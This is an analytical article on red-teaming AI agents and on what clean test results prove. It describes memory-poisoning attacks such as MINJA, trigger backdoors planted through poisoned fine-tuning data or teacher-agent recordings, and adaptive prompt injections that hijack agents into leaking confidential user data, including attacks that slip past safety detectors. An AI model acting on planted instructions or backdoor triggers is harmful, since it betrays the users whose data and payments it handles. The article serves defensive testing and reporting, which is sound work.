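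An attacker may not need a web page to plant false records in an agent's memory. TechRadar also describes MINJA, an attack that did this through ordinary use of the agent, without access to the memory store. On three models, it got its records into memory more than 95% of the time and achieved its goal more than 70% of the time. A later paper pointed out that these figures came from idealised conditions, so they probably overstate the danger to a real product.

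This case also fits prompt-injection testing best, because the hostile text usually arrives as an injection. Microsoft's red team often found the two together, and one successful injection was enough to affect later sessions. But many tests would miss this later effect, because testers often reset the assistant after each run to compare runs fairly, which also erases its memory. An injection that has no visible effect at first but misdirects a payment days later would then count as a failed attack.

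Hadis Karimipour of the University of Calgary and other researchers studied this delay in 2,614 simulated attacks on agents with memory. *AI Agents Can Now Remember and Hackers Can “Poison” Their Memories*, an article by one of the researchers in Homeland Security News Wire, explains that some attacks looked like normal behaviour for much of an interaction. Checks that examined one step at a time could miss attacks that changed the agent gradually or waited for a trigger. Testers therefore need to keep the memory between sessions, give the agent unrelated work and later make a request that should bring up the planted note.

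The full-stack team can help by examining how the application stores each note. Forcepoint proposes recording where a memory came from and whether the user confirmed it, and holding back any new memory that contradicts an old one. The company running the assistant could then find and remove every memory that came from a hostile page. If nobody tests the memory, deleting a malicious email may accomplish little, because the assistant can keep acting on a note it made from that email weeks earlier.

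### A backdoor that web text sets off

The hardest case to assign to a single style is a backdoor that an attacker plants by poisoning a model's training data and later triggers through a web page. The rare trigger in Hu and colleagues' study of agent backdoors could work this way.

In *Backdoor-Powered Prompt Injection Attacks Nullify Defense Methods*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) tested how such a backdoor would affect a defence against injection. They fine-tuned three small open models on 100,000 examples, 2% of which were poisoned to teach the models to ignore the user's request and follow any instruction surrounded by a trigger. The instructions in the poisoned examples were harmless, so a reviewer searching the data for malicious requests would have found none. The researchers then trained the models with several defences. The strongest was SecAlign, which teaches a model to follow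 the user's instruction rather than one in the data it reads.

The tests covered 500 cases in which injected text was meant to get phishing content into the reply. Without a defence, the best ordinary injection succeeded in every case on two of the models and in 71% of cases on the third. After SecAlign training, ordinary injections succeeded in at most 0.4% of cases, but injections with the trigger still succeeded in 97.8% to 98.2% of cases.

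A prompt-injection team that tested these models before and after the training would report a huge improvement, and it would be right about ordinary attacks. It would find the remaining problem only if it knew or guessed the trigger. The attack's first step is difficult, though, because the attacker has to get 2,000 examples (2% of 100,000) into the fine-tuning data.

Boisvert and colleagues found a way to plant a backdoor without access to the training data. Developers sometimes train a small agent on recordings of a more capable one, the teacher, as it uses websites or other tools. If a page contains a prompt injection and the teacher follows it, the recording shows the teacher reading certain text and then doing something harmful, and the small agent learns to respond to that text in the same way. In one set-up, the attacker tampered with 5% of the teacher's tasks, which produced 200 poisoned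 recordings out of 4,000.

In experiments, a few poisoned recordings were enough to make an agent leak confidential user information more than 80% of the time when the trigger appeared. The agents still did their normal tasks well. Four models meant to detect unsafe behaviour failed to stop the attack, as did a method that examines a model's weights.

Adversarial machine-learning researchers are best suited to handle both cases, because the lasting fault is in the model and they know how to trace it to the training data. If the data came from a teacher agent, they also need someone to test the teacher for prompt injection before the recording starts. Most companies would probably overlook this test because no customer uses the teacher.

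If no team is responsible for the problem, a company that catches its agent following instructions on a hostile web page will probably treat the incident as an ordinary prompt injection. It might block the page and add the wording to a filter, but the model would still have the backdoor, and the attacker could put the trigger on another page with a different instruction.

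## How much does a clean result prove?

A clean result shows that the testers did not find what they were looking for with the methods they used at the time. In 1972, Anderson thought that a failed attack left a computer system's security unknown. People who test AI products can often conclude more than that, but how much more depends on the style of testing.

Full-stack testing gives the firmest answers, at least to narrow questions. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that conventional security flaws are usually reproducible, unlike much harmful model output. If a junior employee's account could open the payroll folder, testers can repeat the request after the repair and see whether the server refuses it. Sometimes they can check every case. An office assistant with 40 internal functions and five kinds of user account has only 200 combinations to test.

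But these answers cover only the agreed scope on the day of the test. Digital NSW's *Test and verify security*, a guide from the Australian state of New South Wales, warns that a secure technology can become insecure when someone publishes a new vulnerability. A company that tested its virtual machines in September 2026 could have received a clean report and still been exposed to the Linux flaw that Yibelo disclosed in October. The guide recommends penetration tests before and after launch, and after any significant change.

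How much a clean result proves also depends on the test environment. *Penetration testing*, a standard from the UK Health Security Agency, advises teams to test in an environment that closely mirrors the live one. If the test copy of the assistant blocks outbound connections and the live copy doesn't, a clean result on the test copy doesn't show that the live copy would also pass.

### Backdoors that stay silent

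Adversarial machine-learning researchers have a harder problem, because a backdoor can remain inactive on every input they try. Suppose a trigger appears in one of every million ordinary requests and always activates the backdoor. A test of 10,000 ordinary requests would have only a 1% chance of including it. Good scores on ordinary tasks don't rule out a backdoor either, since Hu and colleagues' poisoned models did about as well on them as clean models.

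The company could learn more from a scan of the model file if someone had measured how well the scanner works. Suppose one model in 100 has a backdoor, and the scanner catches 80% of backdoors with no false alarms. A clean scan would lower the chance of a backdoor from 1% to about 0.2%. If the scanner caught only 10% of backdoors, the chance would still be about 0.9%.

A clean result against evasion attacks can occasionally come close to proof, because randomised smoothing provides a guarantee for some inputs. The guarantee covers only changes below a certain size, and only inputs that somebody has checked.

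### The most that zero successes can show

A prompt-injection test samples from an endless set of possible inputs. Suppose testers send the office assistant 300 hostile emails and none of them works. Let p be the true success rate and n the number of attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance that all of them fail is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, set that chance to 5%:

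(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

After 300 failed attacks, the testers can say with 95% confidence that the true success rate is below about 1%. At a rate of 1%, an attacker who sent 10,000 emails would succeed about 100 times. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000, the testers would need 30,000 attempts without a success.

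Medical researchers use the same rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* cautions that seeing no cases doesn't show that a treatment is harmless, and recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for side effects, how many patients they studied and for how long.

The rule also applies to subgroups, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out for patients of different ages. If the 300 attempts were spread evenly over six routes into the assistant, such as emails, attachments and calendar invitations, each route had only 50, so its limit is about 6%.

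Repeating the same attack adds less information than trying new ones. Suppose the 300 attempts were ten wordings, each sent 30 times. The testers would know a lot about those ten but little about any others. Even if they had picked the ten at random from everything attackers might write, as many as 26% of all wordings could work reliably, because ten random picks would still miss all of those about 5% of the time (0.74^10).

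Scoring errors also weaken a clean result. If the program that judges the attempts notices only 60% of real successes, a limit of 1% on the successes it notices allows a true rate of about 1.7%. Chouldechova and colleagues give the general relationship for a single attempt at each goal:

expected measured rate = T × p + F × (1 − p),

where T is the share of real successes that the judge recognises and F is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. In their example, attacks truly succeed half the time against each of two systems, and the judge is right about 80% of the outputs from each. Yet the expected measured rates are 60% and 46%, because the judge makes different kinds of mistake on the two systems.

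### Attackers choose what to try next

The 3/n limit assumes that later attempts will resemble the ones in the test. An attacker who studies each failure and changes the next attempt breaks this assumption. Suppose the testers never tried a wording that works nine times out of ten. An attacker who finds it can send only that one, and 10,000 emails would then produce about 9,000 successes instead of 100.

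*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) found that published defences which had looked strong against fixed attacks generally failed against attackers who adapted to them.

*PIPETTE*, a November 2026 study by researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH Royal Institute of Technology, reports results for both kinds of attack on the same model. The model was a version of Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B trained with a defence called SecOPD. One fixed attack failed in all 420 test cases, which gives a 3/n limit of about 0.7%. The researchers then used a search program that made up to 248 attempts per case and learned from the results. It hijacked the agent in 12 of 40 cases, or 30%.

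These two results are compatible. If each attempt had an independent 0.7% chance of success, an attacker making 248 attempts would succeed at least once about 83% of the time, so repeated attempts alone could explain the difference. The 40 cases were also unusually vulnerable. Still, someone who saw only the first result could badly underestimate what a persistent attacker can do.

A report therefore needs to describe the attacker as well as the number of attempts. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) uses two types of attacker. The non-adaptive attacker doesn't know the defence and uses a fixed pop-up and landing page for each attack. The adaptive attacker can query the defended agent for up to ten rounds and use the responses to improve the pages.

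### More successful attacks, but not more kinds

Developers often retrain a model on the attacks their testers find. A clean retest with the same attacks shows that the model has learned to resist them, but it may not resist others. The main experiment in *PIPETTE* tested whether a larger collection of successful attacks produces a better defence.

The researchers ran two automated attackers, PISmith and RL-Hammer, on 560 practice cases. Against Qwen3-4B, a small open model, PISmith produced 7,132 working attacks and RL-Hammer 4,282. PISmith succeeded at least once in 69% of the cases and RL-Hammer in 33%.

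The researchers then retrained copies of the model on each collection and tested them on 40 new cases with three attacks that were not in the training data. They repeated the experiment with Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and used two retraining methods. One trained the model to copy correct actions. The other, reinforcement learning, rewarded it for finishing the user's task without carrying out the attacker's.

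The table shows how many of the 40 cases ended in a hijacking under whichever of the three attacks worked best. The last column is for the researchers' own automated attacker.

| Model and retraining method | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | PIPETTE's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 | 19 | 8 |
| Qwen3-4B, copying correct actions | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 10 | 11 | 4 |
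| Llama-3.1-8B, copying correct actions | 6 | 8 | 2 |

PISmith supplied more attacks for both models, but its collection led to a weaker defence in three of the four set-ups. Only the difference between 19 and 11 is large. The other differences are one or two cases and could easily be chance. The experiment shows that a larger collection can give worse protection, but not how often this happens.

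Size wasn't the problem, because PIPETTE's collection was the largest of the three for both models, with 8,299 attacks for Qwen, yet it led to the fewest hijackings in every set-up. The researchers' explanation is that the other two attackers found a few strategies that worked, such as claiming that the user's task was already finished, and kept rewording them.

To test this, they had a language model describe how each successful attack redirected the agent, then reduced the descriptions to a list of basic strategies. A second model graded, from 0 to 1, how well the list explained attacks from outside the collection. For Qwen, RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20 and PISmith's stopped improving early, while PIPETTE's reached about 0.60.

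PIPETTE uses the same kind of grade to reward its attacker for variety:

extra reward = S × (1 − E),

where S is 1 if the attack works and 0 if it fails, and E is how fully the strategies already on the list explain it. A reworded old attack earns almost nothing extra, and neither does a strange new one that fails. The researchers update the list during training and keep the earlier strategies on it, so the attacker can't earn the reward again by going back to them.

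The second part of the remedy retrains the agent to check, before it acts, whether the material it has just read contains instructions and whether each planned action serves the user's request. This is meant to stop an attack while still letting the agent finish the user's task. Simpler retraining often interfered with the user's task. Llama finished 40% of ordinary tasks before retraining, but only 15% after it was trained to copy correct actions on RL-Hammer's cases. With the full PIPETTE method, it finished 41%.

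After the full treatment, fixed attacks succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average against the two small models. Adaptive attackers did better, hijacking GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, in up to 4 of 40 cases, down from 37 before the treatment.

The researchers chose the 40 cases because simple attacks had already worked on them against an unprotected Qwen3-4B, so the results are a stress test and not an estimate of how often attacks succeed in general. The adaptive attacks used a small model and about 250 attempts per case, so a better-funded attacker might do better. Nobody has checked the strategy grades against human judgement. The researchers don't claim that lack of variety fully explains the weaker defences. They also ran only one round of attack and retraining, so they couldn't have found weaknesses that the retraining itself created.

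The idea has some independent support. *AutoPI* (2026) cites another experiment in which developers added attacks based mostly on two templates to a model's training. Afterwards, the success rate of an unfamiliar family of attacks rose from 25.7% to 30.7%. *AutoPI* itself measures coverage as the share of known techniques that succeed at least once. This is easier to interpret than a count of successful prompts, though it can't include techniques missing from the list.

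### The charge of "security theater"

*Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, a survey by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that presenting AI red teaming as the answer to every risk comes close to security theater, which makes people feel safer without doing much to protect them. Even so, in each of the six exercises the researchers studied, red teamers found harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed.

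All six red-teaming exercises the researchers examined found problems, but none led to a decision not to release the model. Only three resulted in public examples of the harmful behaviour, and it was often impossible to tell whether the developers had fixed it. The researchers warn that red teaming could become an "approval-stamping process", in which a company announces that it tested a model but doesn't say what it found or fixed.

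Time limits also affected what testers looked for. Paid crowdworkers had about 30 to 50 minutes per task, and some kept returning to the same kind of harm because it was easy to produce. Testers may not have tried harder attacks. In two other exercises, testing lasted six or seven months before release.

The researchers relied on public reports and acknowledge that companies may do more in private. Their cases involve models from 2023 or earlier. Every model was released, but that is weak evidence of security theater, since a developer might have fixed the serious problems first. However, without a public account of the fixes, outsiders can't tell whether a developer did this or changed little.

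Majumdar and colleagues object that companies mostly attack finished models, whereas red teaming began as a way to question a plan before anyone carried it out. They propose instead testing the whole system through seven stages: inception, design, data, development, deployment, maintenance and retirement.

At inception, a red team would ask whether the office needs an AI assistant and what the company must never allow it to do. During maintenance, the team would check whether the assistant's performance had declined or its behaviour had changed. At retirement, the team would look for old emails left in backups. Testing the model would be only one part of this work, and the team would use its findings about the model to guide its work on the wider system, and vice versa.

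This would catch failures that a test shortly before launch can't. But Majumdar and colleagues propose the framework without testing it, so they have no figures for how many more problems it would find or what it would cost. They acknowledge that the work would be difficult to coordinate and that conventional security methods may not transfer well to AI. A red team with such a broad remit could also end up doing much of a company's ordinary risk management.

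### Microsoft's answer

Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge the scepticism about red teaming and reply, in part, that nobody should expect it to prove a product safe. They cite theoretical work showing that if a language model has any chance of producing an output, some sufficiently long prompt will elicit it. They aim to make an attack cost more than the attacker would gain, so they recommend repeated rounds of testing and repair, which Microsoft used on its Phi-3 models.

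The 3/n rule shows how little testers can learn about that cost from a small test. If each attempt costs c dollars and succeeds with probability p, an attacker pays c/p dollars per success on average. Suppose an email costs a tenth of a cent. After 300 clean attempts, p could still be 1%, so a success might cost only ten cents. To show that a success costs at least $100, the testers would need 300,000 independent attempts without one.

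An attacker who adapts probably puts most of their effort into finding an attack that succeeds. If skilled testers with good access spend three months on a product and find nothing, that is better evidence of how much effort an attack would take than thousands of automated repeats would be.

Bullwinkel and colleagues also distinguish red teaming from safety benchmarking. Benchmarks make models easy to compare because every model gets the same questions, while red teamers explore harms that no benchmark covers yet.

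This is a good answer to the complaint that red teams use varied and loosely structured methods, because exploration needs some freedom, but it doesn't answer the complaint about disclosure. It also means that a company whose testers were exploring rather than measuring a failure rate can't present their lack of findings as evidence that failures are rare.

### What a report should state

A reader can weigh a clean result only if the report describes the test in some detail.

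| Item | What the report should state | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Style | Which of the three kinds of testing the team did | A clean prompt test gives no assurance about file permissions |
| Scope | The product version, dates, components and harms covered | A later model or system prompt may behave differently |
| Access | Whether testers had source code, model files, training data or only an ordinary account | Testers with little access may miss flaws that an insider would find |
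| Attempts | The number of attempts, distinct techniques and repeats, and whether attackers could adapt | A reader can calculate the 3/n limit and judge whether it applies |
| Scoring | What counted as success, who or what judged it, and how often the judge was wrong | A poor judge can hide successes or invent them |
| Omissions | What the team knowingly left untested, and why | The next team knows where to start |

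Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the judge's error rates separately for each system and attack method, and checking that the test requests are harmful. They examined ten requests from one published set that were supposed to violate OpenAI's rules on political activity. Only one was a clear violation, so answering the other nine may not be a failure.

The Carnegie Mellon researchers would add the resources used, whether the test met goals set beforehand, the repairs that followed and any other evaluations of the product. They accept that publishing every successful attack could help criminals. But cost figures carry much less risk, and a list of untested areas helps buyers judge whether the testing covered their own use of the product. Zorz suggests buyers also ask how often a protected agent still finishes its job.

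For the office assistant, a useful report of a clean result might say that two testers with access to the source code spent ten days on the November version. They sent 300 hostile emails in ten wordings and did not adapt them to the assistant's responses. A program checked the assistant's logs and found no unauthorised messages, and 288 of the 300 summaries were correct. The report would also say that the testers did not try attachments or calendar invitations, and that nobody examined the model for backdoors. A company that receives attachments from its suppliers every day would then know to test those next.
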